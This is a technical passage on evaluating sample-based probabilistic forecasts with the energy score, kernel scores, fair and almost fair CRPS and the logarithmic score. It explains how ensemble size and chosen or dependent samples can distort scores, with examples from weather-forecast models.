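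ES(P, y) = E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β.

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast P, E means an average over those draws, and the exponent β is usually 1. With one quantity and β = 1, this score is the CRPS. For a finite set of samples, the averages are taken over the samples and over all pairs of samples, as before.

To see why the honest forecast does best, let Y and Y′ be independent draws from the true distribution Q. Reporting P has an expected score of E‖X − Y‖^β − ½E‖X − X′‖^β. Reporting Q has an expected score of E‖Y − Y′‖^β − ½E‖Y − Y′‖^β, or simply ½E‖Y − Y′‖^β. The expected loss from reporting P instead of Q is therefore

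E‖X − Y‖^β − ½E‖X − X′‖^β − ½E‖Y − Y′‖^β.

Twice this quantity is the energy distance between P and Q, though some authors use that name for its square root. If the exponent is above 0 and below 2 and the averages are finite, the energy distance is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the energy score is strictly proper. When the repair is equally likely to take 3, 4 or 8 days and the forecaster puts every sample at 4, the expected loss is 1.667 − 0 − 1.111 = 0.556, which is the difference between the expected scores of 1.67 and 1.11 above.

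The energy distance with β = 1 detects any difference between two distributions, for a geometric reason. Suppose all the samples and the outcome are projected onto a line, and the CRPS is calculated from these projections. Kanazawa (2025) explains in *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* that averaging this CRPS over lines in all directions gives the energy score, apart from a constant factor. A wrong forecast can therefore avoid an expected loss only if its projections match those of the true distribution in every direction. By a standard theorem, two distributions with the same projections in every direction are identical. This does not establish how much an error in the dependence alone changes the score.

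With an exponent of 2, the score is the squared distance between the outcome and the average of the samples. In the repair example, the samples 3, 4 and 8 average 5, which is also the outcome, so they get a perfect score of zero. Their mean squared distance to the outcome and half the mean squared distance between them are both 4.667, which cancel. The samples 0, 5 and 10 would also score zero. The score is still proper, but it gives no incentive to report the right spread.

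With an exponent of 3, the score isn't proper. If the outcome is 5 days, the samples 3, 4 and 8 score 12 − 21.1 = −9.1, whereas three samples at 5 score zero, so a forecaster who was certain of 5 days would get a better score by pretending to be unsure. With an exponent of zero, every distance between different values counts as 1, so the score doesn't distinguish near misses from distant ones.

Straight-line distances also depend on units. If a sample contains a repair time in days and a cost in pounds, differences of hundreds of pounds will outweigh differences of a few days. Evaluators therefore need to put such quantities on comparable scales before using the energy score. Multiplying every quantity by the same factor does not change the ranking of forecasts.

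### Kernel scores and other distances

The CRPS and the energy score belong to a wider family, the kernel scores, which use the same formula with other measures of distance. If h(x, x′) measures how different two outcomes are, the score is

E h(X, y) − ½ E h(X, X′).

Not every choice of h works. Waghmare and Ziegel require h to be symmetric and to satisfy

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ h(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ 0

for any outcomes xᵢ and any weights aᵢ that add up to zero. To see why, let aᵢ be the forecast probability of xᵢ minus its true probability. These differences add up to zero, and the expected loss from the wrong forecast is −½ times the double sum. The condition therefore ensures that a wrong forecast never has a better expected score than the truth. For strict propriety, the sum must also be below zero whenever the forecast and the truth differ.

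The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is a kernel score in which the distance is 1 between different answers and 0 between identical ones. A forecast that gives the event probability p scores (1 − p) − p(1 − p) = (1 − p)² if the event happens. Gneiting and Raftery also describe a kernel score for directions, which measures distance around a circle, so a wind forecast of 359 degrees is close to an outcome of 1 degree.

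Other choices of h focus the score on the outcomes that matter to a user. Suppose the workshop's customer has a replacement machine for the first six days and cares only about longer repairs. Replacing every value below 6 with 6 turns the samples into 6, 6 and 8 and the outcome into 6. The score is then 0.667 − 0.444 = 0.222, which equals the part of the original integral above six days. This is called the threshold-weighted CRPS in scoringrules. It is still proper, but errors below the threshold don't affect it.

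Waghmare and Ziegel show that, up to a constant factor, the CRPS is the only kernel score for single-number outcomes that stays the same when the same number is added to the forecast and the outcome, and doubles when both are doubled. They also show that kernel scores treat errors symmetrically, so forecasting P when the truth is Q has the same expected loss as forecasting Q when the truth is P. Under mild conditions, no other proper scores have this symmetry.

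### Near misses and overconfidence

The CRPS gives credit for being close to the outcome, whereas the logarithmic score depends only on the probability or probability density the forecast gave the actual outcome. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* argues that giving this credit can produce misleading results. For a given forecast, the CRPS is best when the outcome is at the forecast's median, even if the forecast gave that value no probability. For example, if the samples are 2, 4, 8 and 10 days, a repair that takes 6 days scores 1.25, although it is at least two days from every sample. A repair that takes 3 days gets a worse score of 1.75, although it is only one day from two of the samples.

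This does not reward dishonesty, because a forecaster chooses the report but not the outcome. But the CRPS, like the weighted interval score in the hospital-bed example, can give a better score to the forecast that assigned the actual outcome less probability. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (Krüger, Lerch and colleagues, 2016) describes the choice between the two approaches as ultimately subjective. The choice seems to depend on what the numbers mean. A forecast that is off by one day is still useful for planning a repair, but a forecast that is off by one route number is no use to a bus passenger.

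The two scores also penalize overconfidence differently. Suppose the outcome follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and forecasters know its mean but misjudge its spread:

| Reported standard deviation | Expected CRPS | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.610 | 2.23 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.564 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 1.74 |

Reporting half the true standard deviation worsens the expected CRPS by only 8%, while reporting double worsens it by 16%. The CRPS therefore ranks the overconfident forecast above the underconfident one, and the logarithmic score does the opposite. An evaluator worried about overconfidence should also check calibration.

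The small penalty may also matter in training, which can stop before reaching the true distribution even with a strictly proper score. In *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) trained networks to produce possible images from incomplete, noisy measurements. On most of their imaging problems, adding the energy score to training improved coverage but left the networks overconfident. In a simple example where the forecast's mean was wrong, changing its spread made little difference to the energy score, so noisy training steps were less likely to correct the spread.

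### Why samples are not enough for the logarithmic score

None of the three samples was 5 days, so the forecast gives the outcome a probability of zero and the logarithmic penalty is infinite. Rounding to whole days doesn't help, because there is still no sample at 5. If an evaluator measures repair times precisely, almost every outcome will differ from every sample, and all forecasters will get the same infinite penalty.

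The usual remedy is to smooth the samples. An evaluator replaces each sample with a narrow bell curve and averages the curves to get a density, which is positive everywhere. But the evaluator has to choose how wide the curves are, and the score depends on that choice. These are the logarithmic scores of the samples 3, 4 and 8 for two possible outcomes:

| Standard deviation of each curve | Repair takes 5 days | Repair takes 14 days |
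|---|---|---|
| 0.5 days | 3.32 | 73.3 |
| 1 day | 2.30 | 20.0 |
| 2 days | 2.12 | 7.2 |

The forecaster's samples are the same in every row. The CRPS for a 14-day repair is 7.89 and doesn't depend on a choice of smoothing width. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) warns that this width can matter a great deal when the outcome falls in the tails, as it does here. Smoothing also widens the forecast. A width of 2 days raises the variance from 4.7 to 8.7, so the evaluator is scoring a much less certain forecast than the samples represent.

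More samples reduce the problem only slowly. Krüger and colleagues drew samples repeatedly from a known distribution and measured how closely each method recovered it. With smoothing, results under the logarithmic score varied widely between runs, even with large samples. The CRPS needs no smoothing, and its expected value approaches that of the underlying distribution as the number of samples grows, provided the distribution has a finite mean. Krüger and colleagues could prove the same for the logarithmic score only under strict conditions that are hard to check in practice.

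The choice of score can affect which forecasting method looks better. Kanazawa compared two methods on 300 small simulated data sets. Kanazawa's own method did clearly better on the energy score, averaging 0.538 against 0.544. The other method did better on the logarithmic score after smoothing, with 1.86 against 2.01, but that difference was not statistically significant. Kanazawa advises caution with the logarithmic result because it depends on the smoothing width.

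Some evaluators fit a single normal distribution to the samples. The logarithmic score then depends on the samples only through their mean and standard deviation, so a forecast with two separate peaks gets the same score as one with a single peak in the middle if their means and standard deviations match.

If a model can supply the distribution each sample was drawn from, averaging those distributions is a better way to get a density than smoothing the samples. Many statistical models can do this, because they first draw the parameters of a known distribution and then draw the sample from it. In the simulation by Krüger and colleagues, averaging 50 such distributions gave a better approximation under the logarithmic score than smoothing 20,000 samples.

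## How does the number of samples change the score?

The average unadjusted score of a sample forecast improves as the number of samples grows, even if the forecaster learns nothing new. With few samples, the Brier score and the CRPS also reward overconfidence. In Ferro's simplest example, an event has probability 1/4 and the forecast is a single yes-or-no sample, which the Brier score treats as a stated probability of 1 or 0. A forecaster who always answers "no" is wrong a quarter of the time and averages 0.25. An honest forecaster draws "yes" a quarter of the time and is wrong whenever the draw and the outcome differ, which happens with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 and gives an average score of 0.375.

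Suppose the event has probability q, and each of m independent samples is "yes" with probability p. The share of "yes" samples varies by chance around p, with variance p(1 − p)/m, and squaring the error adds this variance to the score. The expected unadjusted Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)² + p(1 − p)/m.

The first two terms are the expected score for stating p directly. The third is a penalty for random variation, and a forecaster can reduce it by moving p towards 0 or 1. The best choice is

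p = ½ + (q − ½) × m/(m − 1),

which is further from one half than the truth. For an event with probability 1/4, this gives 0 for two samples, 0.17 for four and 0.21 for eight, matching Ferro's figures. When the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is zero, and this happens for any event with a probability below 1/(2m). With ten samples, a forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by never sampling an event that has less than a 5% chance.

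### Too little spread under the CRPS

The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all deadlines, so it has the same bias. In its distance form, m of the m² pairs match a sample with itself, which multiplies the reward for spread by c = 1 − 1/m.

For normal forecasts, the effect has an exact formula. Let the outcome follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the samples come independently from one with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The difference between a sample and the outcome then has standard deviation √(1 + s²), and the difference between two samples has standard deviation s√2. The mean size of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the expected unadjusted CRPS is

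√(2/π) × [√(1 + s²) − cs/√2].

Its slope is zero when s/√(1 + s²) = c/√2. Squaring both sides and solving gives the best variance:

s² = c²/(2 − c²).

| Number of samples | Best standard deviation (truth is 1) | Improvement over honest samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 4% |
| 8 | 0.79 | 1% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.04% |

The first three standard deviations match those in Ferro's paper. With two samples, the expected scores of the overconfident and honest forecasters are 0.746 and 0.846, respectively. With unlimited samples, these scores would be 0.640 and 0.564, so the two-sample score ranks the worse distribution first. With 50 samples, the bias hardly matters for ranking forecasts.

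The bias does not depend on the forecast being normal. In *On the effect of ensemble size* (Ferro, Richardson and Weigel, 2008), the expected unadjusted CRPS exceeds its value for an unlimited ensemble by

E|X − X′|/(2m),

where X and X′ are two different samples from the same forecast. Wide forecasts therefore lose more from having few samples than narrow ones do, whatever the outcome turns out to be.

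### Fair scores

A score is fair if independent samples get the best expected score when they come from the true distribution of the outcome. The expectation is over both the samples and the outcome. Fairness is propriety applied to the distribution behind the samples, and it assumes that the forecaster draws the samples at random rather than choosing them.

If i of the m samples are "yes", and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the fair Brier score is

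(i/m − y)² − i(m − i)/(m²(m − 1)).

The second term is an unbiased estimate of the penalty for random variation. The whole formula simplifies to the share of pairs of different samples in which both samples are wrong. If two of four samples are wrong, both are wrong in one of the six pairs, so the fair score is 1/6 and the unadjusted score is 1/4. Two independent draws are both wrong with probability p² when the event does not happen and (1 − p)² when it does. In each case, this probability equals the Brier score for stating p.

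The fair CRPS divides the sum over pairs by m(m − 1) instead of m²:

(1/m) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − [1/(2m(m − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

In the repair example, the samples were 3, 4 and 8 days and the outcome was 5. The distances over all ordered pairs of samples add up to 20. Dividing by six instead of nine gives a mean of 3.333, which lowers the score from 0.889 to 2 − 1.667 = 0.333. Averaging how far the outcome falls outside each pair's range gives the same score. The outcome is one day outside the range from 3 to 4 but inside the ranges from 3 to 8 and from 4 to 8, so the average miss is a third of a day. The same change of divisor makes the energy score fair, as the scoringrules guide shows.

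Ferro also proved a general theorem for yes-or-no events. Write s(i, y) for the score when i of the m samples are "yes". A score that depends only on this count and the outcome can be fair only if

(m − i)[s(i + 1, 0) − s(i, 0)] = i[s(i − 1, 1) − s(i, 1)]

for every i from 0 to m, leaving out the undefined scores at the two ends, whose multiplier is zero. The condition is also sufficient if an extra "yes" never improves the score when the event fails to happen.

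Setting i = 0 gives s(1, 0) = s(0, 0), so a single wrong "yes" must get the same score as no "yes" at all. Rare events require this. If an event has a tiny probability q, honest sampling produces a "yes" with probability about mq, and that "yes" is nearly always wrong, since the probability of a correct "yes" is only about mq². If a lone wrong "yes" were penalized at all, the forecaster would score better by never sampling the event.

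With two or three samples, the fair Brier score is the only fair score that gives 0 when every sample is right, gives 1 when every sample is wrong, and treats "yes" and "no" alike. With four samples, other fair scores also meet these conditions. The penalty for two wrong samples can be any number a from 0 to 1/4, and the penalty for three is then 1 − 3a.

An unpenalized wrong sample can cause trouble in training. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) points out that if all samples but one equal the outcome, the fair CRPS places no constraint on the last one. If a repair takes five days, the samples 5, 5 and 50 get a perfect fair score of zero, whereas their unadjusted score is 5. One remedy is an "almost fair" CRPS, a weighted average of the two versions. With 95% of the weight on the fair version, these samples would score 0.25, though a small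 part of the original bias would remain.

### How many samples each score needs

The minimum number of samples depends on the score's degree as a polynomial in p, the probability that a sample is "yes". If a forecaster draws m independent yes-or-no samples, the probability of any particular sequence is a product of m factors, each either p or 1 − p. Whatever score an evaluator assigns to each sequence, the expected score is a weighted sum of those products, so it is a polynomial in p of degree at most m. *V-ECE* (2026) gives a short proof that the reverse also holds, so m samples allow unbiased estimates of exactly these polynomials. *Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) states the same result for more than two possible outcomes.

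With one sample, the polynomial is a straight line. For a repair with a 0.4 chance of finishing within four days, the expected Brier score of a single sample is 0.4 + 0.2p, the same line that made absolute error improper for stated probabilities. A sloping line has its lowest point at an end, so honest sampling can be optimal for every belief between 0 and 1 only if the line is always flat, which means the score doesn't depend on the sample. These are the only fair scores for one sample, and Ferro calls them trivial.

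Two independent samples are enough for an unbiased estimate of the Brier score, because the score contains no power of the predicted probability p higher than p². The same is true of the CRPS, which is the Brier score integrated over all thresholds. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) estimates a Brier score for text from samples alone.

No fixed number of samples is enough for an unbiased estimate of the logarithmic score. The expected value of such an estimate is a polynomial in p, which stays finite as p approaches zero, while the penalty −ln p grows without limit, so the two cannot match for every p. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) gives the analogy of a gambler who loses 100 times in a row on a slot machine. The machine probably pays out less than 1% of the time, but the gambler can't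 tell from the losses whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.01%. The difference barely affects the gambler's expected winnings, but the lower rate adds 2.3 to the logarithmic penalty.

Their solution is to keep drawing until a sample matches the outcome. If the match comes on draw K, the penalty is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1),

or zero if the first draw matches. The average is exactly −ln p, because

−ln p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …,

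and (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that the first k draws all miss. The method needs 1/p draws on average, so an outcome with a probability of 0.1% takes about 1,000. It never finishes if the model cannot produce the outcome, and it works only for discrete outcomes.

The score can also be corrected for the number of samples by assuming a shape for the distribution. Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2014), in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score*, fitted a normal distribution to each ensemble of samples and derived a correction to the fitted distribution's logarithmic score. The correction needs at least four samples and is exact only if they come from a normal distribution. Without it, five samples from the true distribution score almost 40% worse on average than the distribution itself.

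The uncorrected logarithmic score also favours too much spread, whereas the CRPS favours too little. Siegert and colleagues show that the best standard deviation is √((m − 1)/(m − 3)) times the true one, which is 1.73 times for four samples and 1.18 times for eight. A few samples sometimes land close together by luck, which makes the fitted curve far too narrow. The logarithmic score penalises this so heavily that drawing from a wider distribution improves the average score. Whether small samples favour overconfidence or underconfidence therefore depends on the score.

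### Samples that influence one another

The usual fair scores can fail if the samples are not independent. Weather services often adjust a raw ensemble to remove known errors, and some methods adjust each member using information from the others. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) works out the effect of such an adjustment on a simulated forecast that needs none. With three members, choosing the adjustment that minimised the fair CRPS gave the ensemble about 2.4 times the spread that its errors justified. The expected fair score fell from 0.564 to 0.446 (lower is better), although independent samples could not have averaged below 0.564.

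Roberts then trained neural networks to correct weekly temperature forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. One network combined information across ensemble members. Its ensembles had about 20% more spread than their errors justified after training on nine members, and 2.8 times as much after training on three. The nine-member version seemed to improve forecasts of departures from normal temperatures two to six weeks ahead when Roberts tested it on nine members, but on 100 members it seemed to make them worse than the raw forecasts. A second network processed each member separately, and its results hardly changed with the number of members.

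Fair scores exist for some forms of dependence between samples. Ferro gives a fair version of the Brier score for samples with a known, constant correlation, but also an example in which only trivial fair scores exist. If the evaluator estimates the correlation from the ensemble being evaluated, the score is no longer fair. Dependence is also a problem when a language model writes a list of values in one answer. The evaluator can apply the fair formula to the list, but has no guarantee that the score rewards the right distribution.

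### When to leave the score unadjusted

A fair score evaluates a distribution that the user of the forecast never sees. If a workshop owner receives three repair times and plans from those alone, giving each a one-in-three chance, the unadjusted 0.889 is the right score for the forecast the owner used. The scoringrules software uses unadjusted scores by default because people generally have to decide using only the samples they have.

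*GenCast* (2023), a paper on a Google DeepMind weather model, used the unadjusted CRPS because the model's forecasts started from a limited set of existing estimates of the current weather. The team could easily produce more forecasts, but only by reusing the same starting points, and the fair CRPS would not have accounted for that reuse.

Siegert and colleagues recommend the correction for developers who test a system with fewer samples than the final version will have, for comparisons between ensembles of different sizes, and for tuning a model's parameters. They tested it on forecasts of average European summer temperature for 1981 to 2010. Under the uncorrected logarithmic score, 29 temperatures picked at random from other years did better than ten members of a physical forecasting model. Under the corrected score, the physical model did better at every ensemble size. The uncorrected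 result is a reason to prefer the 29 past temperatures for someone who must use one of those two ensembles as it is, but the corrected score is the better guide for a weather service deciding which system to give more computing time.

Evaluators can also estimate the score for the number of samples the user will receive, M. For the CRPS, Ferro and colleagues give an estimate that amounts to dividing the mean distance between different samples by 2M and adding the result to the fair score. In the repair example, the estimated score for ten samples is 0.333 + 3.333/20 = 0.5. This estimate seems the most sensible choice when a test uses three samples and the finished product will supply ten.

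The correction often makes little practical difference. In Ferro's comparison of two seasonal rainfall forecasts, it lowered the CRPS from 51 to 49 millimetres a month for the first and from 42 to 39 for the second, so the second still scored better.

In one common test of language models, correcting for the number of samples cannot change how methods of stating confidence rank. The test compares a stated confidence with the share of k sampled answers that are right, and the randomness of that share inflates the squared error. To correct for this, *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts μ̂(1 − μ̂)/(k − 1), where μ̂ is the share of right answers. If six of ten answers are right, the deduction is about 0.027. Every method is compared with the same answers, so each gets the same deduction. With forecast ensembles, the deduction depends on each forecast's own spread, so it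 can change the ranking.

### What a few samples can show

Fair scores remove bias on average, but the result from any one set of samples still varies by chance. If an event has probability p, the share of m independent samples that contain it has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m), so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Rare events are harder to estimate because a small set will usually miss them altogether. The chance that at least one sample contains the event is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

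| Number of samples | Standard error for a 40% event | Chance of seeing a 1% event at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 percentage points | 10% |
| 50 | 7 percentage points | 39% |
| 100 | 5 percentage points | 63% |
| 300 | 3 percentage points | 95% |

It takes 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an event with a 1% probability at least once. For a rare event with probability p, about 3/p samples are enough, so an event with a 0.1% probability needs roughly 3,000. An event's absence from a small set of samples is weak evidence that it is rare, because a set of ten will miss an event with a 26% probability about one time in twenty.

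Seeing a rare event once in a set of samples gives only a rough estimate of its probability. With 300 samples, the standard error for a 1% event is still about 0.6 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 9,900 samples. A forecaster who states probabilities can write "1%" directly, although the number may be wrong.

Pooling forecasts partly solves this problem. A thousand repairs with ten samples each give 10,000 draws, enough to check whether a model predicts very long repairs about as often as they happen. But the ten samples for one machine are too few to show reliably whether that machine has a 1% or a 5% chance of a very long repair.

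## Can a forecaster score better by choosing samples than by drawing them?

Under any scoring rule, a forecaster who chooses her samples can score at least as well as one who draws them at random. This includes the fair scores, whose guarantee covers only random draws. Fricker, Ferro and Stephenson (2013) explain why in *Three recommendations for evaluating climate predictions*.

Suppose the forecaster believes that the outcome follows Q. Because she knows Q and the scoring rule, she can calculate g(x), the expected score of submitting a set of samples x. If she draws the set at random, her expected score is the average of g over all the sets she might draw. At least one of those sets must have an expected score no worse than that average, so she can submit it instead. Drawing does as well as choosing the best set only if every set she might draw has the same expected score, in which case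 the expected score doesn't distinguish between them.

If a repair is equally likely to last 3, 4 or 8 days, three random draws have an average unadjusted CRPS of 1.48, partly because sets such as 8, 8 and 8 sometimes come up. Choosing 3, 4 and 8 as the samples improves the average to 1.11. Under the fair CRPS, random draws average 1.11 and choosing 3, 4 and 8 averages 0.56.

A more elaborate score can't make drawing samples better than the best way of choosing them. The evaluator might score two samples picked at random from the set, add a bonus for sets that pass a test of randomness, or score a whole year's forecasts together. The forecaster's expected score still depends only on the numbers she submits, so some fixed plan for choosing them does at least as well as drawing.

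### The best numbers to choose

For the CRPS, the best numbers follow from a short calculation. Put the samples in order, smallest first, and write x₍ᵢ₎ for the one in position i. When all the distances between samples are added up, x₍ᵢ₎ counts positively against the i − 1 samples below it and negatively against the m − i samples above it. Each pair appears twice, so

Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| = 2 Σᵢ (2i − m − 1) x₍ᵢ₎.

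Putting this into the distance form of the unadjusted CRPS gives

CRPS = (1/m) Σᵢ [ |x₍ᵢ₎ − y| − ((2i − m − 1)/m) x₍ᵢ₎ ].

Each sample now has a term of its own, so the forecaster can set them one at a time. Let F be the CDF of her belief. If she raises x₍ᵢ₎ by a small amount d, its distance to the outcome grows by d with probability F(x₍ᵢ₎) and shrinks by d otherwise, an expected change of d × [2F(x₍ᵢ₎) − 1]. The other part of the term falls by d × (2i − m − 1)/m. The two changes balance where

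F(x₍ᵢ₎) = (i − ½)/m.

With three samples, the best choices are therefore the quantiles at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. Fricker and Ferro both credit this result to Bröcker's *Evaluating raw ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score* (2012).

The fair CRPS has m − 1 in place of m inside the bracket, and the balance moves to

F(x₍ᵢ₎) = (i − 1)/(m − 1).

Under the fair score, the lowest sample belongs at level 0 and the highest at level 1. A normal distribution has no finite quantiles at those levels, so a forecaster with a normal belief can always improve the expected score by moving the two end samples further out. If the outcome has limits, each end sample does equally well anywhere at or beyond its limit. For the repair that takes 3, 4 or 8 days, the samples 0, 4 and 800 have the same expected fair score as 3, 4 and 8.

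These are the expected scores when the outcome follows a standard normal distribution and the forecaster knows it:

| Number of samples | Unadjusted, drawn | Unadjusted, chosen | Fair, drawn | Fair, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.846 | 0.636 | 0.564 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.752 | 0.599 | 0.564 | 0.266 |
| 10 | 0.621 | 0.568 | 0.564 | 0.498 |

Choosing samples never brings the expected unadjusted score below 0.564. That score treats the samples as a complete distribution, and no distribution has a better expected CRPS than the true one. The chosen samples also summarize the forecaster's belief reasonably well, as long as the reader knows they are quantiles.

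With the fair score, a forecaster can choose samples that do better than the true distribution. The end samples hardly need to be moved outward, since −3, 0 and 3 already average 0.266. A user who mistook these samples for random draws would think that outcomes three standard deviations from the centre were common.

Two samples are the extreme case, because their fair CRPS is zero whenever the outcome falls between them. A forecaster who always answers −1,000 and 1,000 gets a perfect score for almost any quantity measured in ordinary units, without knowing anything about it.

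Samples chosen to optimize the unadjusted score cause a milder problem. A set of ten never goes below the 5% quantile or above the 95% quantile, so anyone who pools the sets from a thousand repairs will underestimate how often the forecaster expects a very long repair.

Forcing the forecaster to draw at random doesn't fully solve this, because the unadjusted score favours draws with too little spread. Fricker and colleagues show that, with m samples, the best distribution to draw from is her belief with both tails cut off, at the levels 1/(2m) and 1 − 1/(2m). With three samples, she should draw only from the middle two-thirds of her belief. With one sample, she should always report the median, so if her belief changes little from year to year, she will report almost the same number every time, however much the outcomes vary.

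### How training runs into the same gaps

This can happen without anyone intending it. Training moves a network's parameters in whichever direction lowers the score, so it gets no guidance where the score is flat. *DLESyM-Ocean* (Espinosa, Cresswell-Clay and colleagues, 2026), which describes a network that simulates sea ice and the upper ocean, works out where the fair CRPS is flat.

Training used two ensemble members at a time. If the true temperature lies between the two, the score is zero and neither member gets any correction, whether they are a tenth of a degree or ten degrees away from it. If both members are too warm, the score equals the error of the nearer one, and the further one gets no correction.

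In larger ensembles, the highest and lowest members can also move outward without changing the score. Suppose the highest of M members is above the outcome and moves up by one more degree. Its error adds 1/M of a degree to the score, and its greater distance from the other members subtracts 1/M of a degree. The same cancellation applies when the lowest member is below the outcome and moves down. The score still penalizes the members in between for moving away from the outcome, so the total stays above zero.

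These flat regions don't reward a bad distribution if the network makes each member from its own independent noise. The member at the edge in one training step is in the middle in another, and over many steps the corrections average out to those of the ordinary CRPS. But the corrections do very little to prevent rare samples that are far off. Suppose a repair always takes 5 days, and each of a network's samples has a 99% chance of being 5 days and a 1% chance of being 50. With two samples, the fair score gives a penalty only when both are 50, which happens once in 10,000 forecasts, so the expected penalty is 0.0045 days.

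In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) introduced the almost fair CRPS, the weighted average of the fair and unadjusted scores, to close this gap. They were building an ensemble model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and were concerned partly because networks usually train with numbers stored to only a few digits. This makes members more likely to equal the outcome exactly and leave a remaining member unconstrained. With a weight of α = 0.95 on the fair score, the almost fair CRPS is the mean distance to the outcome minus ½(1 − ε) times the mean distance between different members, where ε = (1 − α)/m.

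For two members, ε is 0.025. A pair on either side of the outcome now receives a penalty of 1.25% of the distance between them, where the fair score gave none. In the example of the stray 50-day samples, the expected penalty rises from 0.0045 to 0.016 days. The drawback is that the score slightly favours narrow forecasts. When the outcome follows a normal distribution and the network draws two members, the best standard deviation is 0.95 times the true one, compared with 0.38 times under the unadjusted score.

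The almost fair score fixes the problem in training but does little to stop a forecaster from scoring better by choosing her samples. Her best pair is now at the 1.25% and 98.75% quantiles instead of at plus and minus infinity. For a standard normal outcome, this pair has an average score of 0.065, compared with 0.578 for honest draws (lower is better).

The almost fair CRPS has worked well as a training score. Lang and colleagues trained one version of their model with four members on a coarse grid and another on a finer grid with two members, to save computing. For medium-range forecasts, the model did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most variables and lead times. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) describes the operational system, which also computes its training score from two members. ECMWF put a second version of that system into service on 12 May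 2026. *IRENE* (2026) uses the almost fair CRPS with ten members for a model that forecasts rain over Italy from radar.

Espinosa and colleagues applied the same idea to the energy score, computed over patches of nine neighbouring grid cells. They say the fair score's gaps persist for patches. But with nine quantities, a pair scores zero only if the outcome lies on the straight line between the two members, which is far less likely than a single number falling between two others. A member that is very far away still gets almost no correction.

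### When members depend on one another

Independent noise stops protecting the fair score once the calculation of one member uses the values of the others, as it did in Roberts's corrected ensembles. His simple correction had the form

new member = b × (ensemble mean) + c × (member − ensemble mean).

In his simulation, the outcome was a signal plus noise, and each member was the same signal plus its own noise. The signal and each noise term had a standard deviation of 1. These forecasts were already reliable, so b and c should both have been 1. With three members, minimising the expected fair CRPS gave b = 0.75 and c = 2.37, so the correction more than doubled every member's distance from the mean.

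Stretching improves the score because the members' distances above and below their mean cancel out. At least one member therefore lies on each side, so stretching widens the ensemble in both directions and makes the outcome more likely to fall between members. Independent draws from a wider distribution don't guarantee this, since all three can land far out on the same side. With two members, the distances are equal and opposite, and Roberts's formula for c has no solution. A bigger stretch then always improves the score, as it did for the forecaster who answered −1,000 and 1,000.

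Roberts measures the damage with the spread–error ratio. It compares how far the members lie from their mean with how far the outcome lies from it:

√[(m + 1)/(m − 1)] × √[(mean squared distance from members to ensemble mean) / (mean squared distance from outcome to ensemble mean)].

Both means are taken over many forecasts. The first factor corrects for the number of members, because a small ensemble has an imprecise mean and its members lie closer to that mean than to the true centre. A reliable ensemble has a ratio of 1 at any size, and a ratio above 1 means the members are too spread out. *Sonny-ENS* (2026), which describes a machine-learned weather ensemble, uses a variant with the same property.

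This is what minimising the fair CRPS did to the reliable forecasts, which had an expected fair score of 0.564 and a ratio of 1 before the correction:

| Number of members | Spread–error ratio | Expected fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.45 | 0.446 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 0.556 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 0.564 |

The three-member score of 0.446 lies between the 0.564 of honest draws and the 0.266 of chosen samples. The correction exploits the same weakness as choosing samples does, but without the true signal it can't place them as well as a forecaster who knows the distribution. When Roberts started from members with half the right amount of noise, the correction again overshot, to a ratio of 2.45.

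The unadjusted CRPS is less vulnerable. It is 0.892 for the three stretched members, clearly worse than the 0.752 for the uncorrected ones, so a disagreement between the two scores is a useful warning. Both formulas use the distances between members to estimate the width of the underlying distribution, and dependence distorts those distances. Changing the divisor to make the score fair for independent members increases the weight of this distortion from (m − 1)/(2m), which is 1/3 for three members, to 1/2.

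However, minimising the unadjusted score can make forecasts vary too little. In the same three-member simulation, it gave a spread–error ratio of exactly 1, but the members' total variance across all forecasts was only 69% of the outcomes' variance, because the correction had pulled every forecast towards the long-run average. The spread–error ratio can't detect this, so Roberts reports the variances as well. He thinks the unadjusted score may be a tolerable compromise when outcomes are highly predictable, but he finds no good choice between the two scores otherwise.

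Roberts's experiments with real temperature forecasts followed the same pattern. When the network that combined information across members was trained on only three members, training was also unstable, and both the spread and the errors reached about ten times those of the raw forecasts. Inside the network, each member's new value includes a weighted sum of the members' distances from the ensemble mean. Roberts suggests this is why the network behaved so much like the simple correction.

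Testing on new data does not expose the problem, because the fault lies in the score, not in overfitting. The network's fair score also looked better in years it had not trained on. Roberts advises against treating the CRPS of a corrected ensemble as a definitive measure of quality without separately checking the ensemble's reliability. The spread–error ratio is one such check, but a ratio of 1 doesn't prove that a forecast is reliable, since too much spread in some conditions can offset too little in others.

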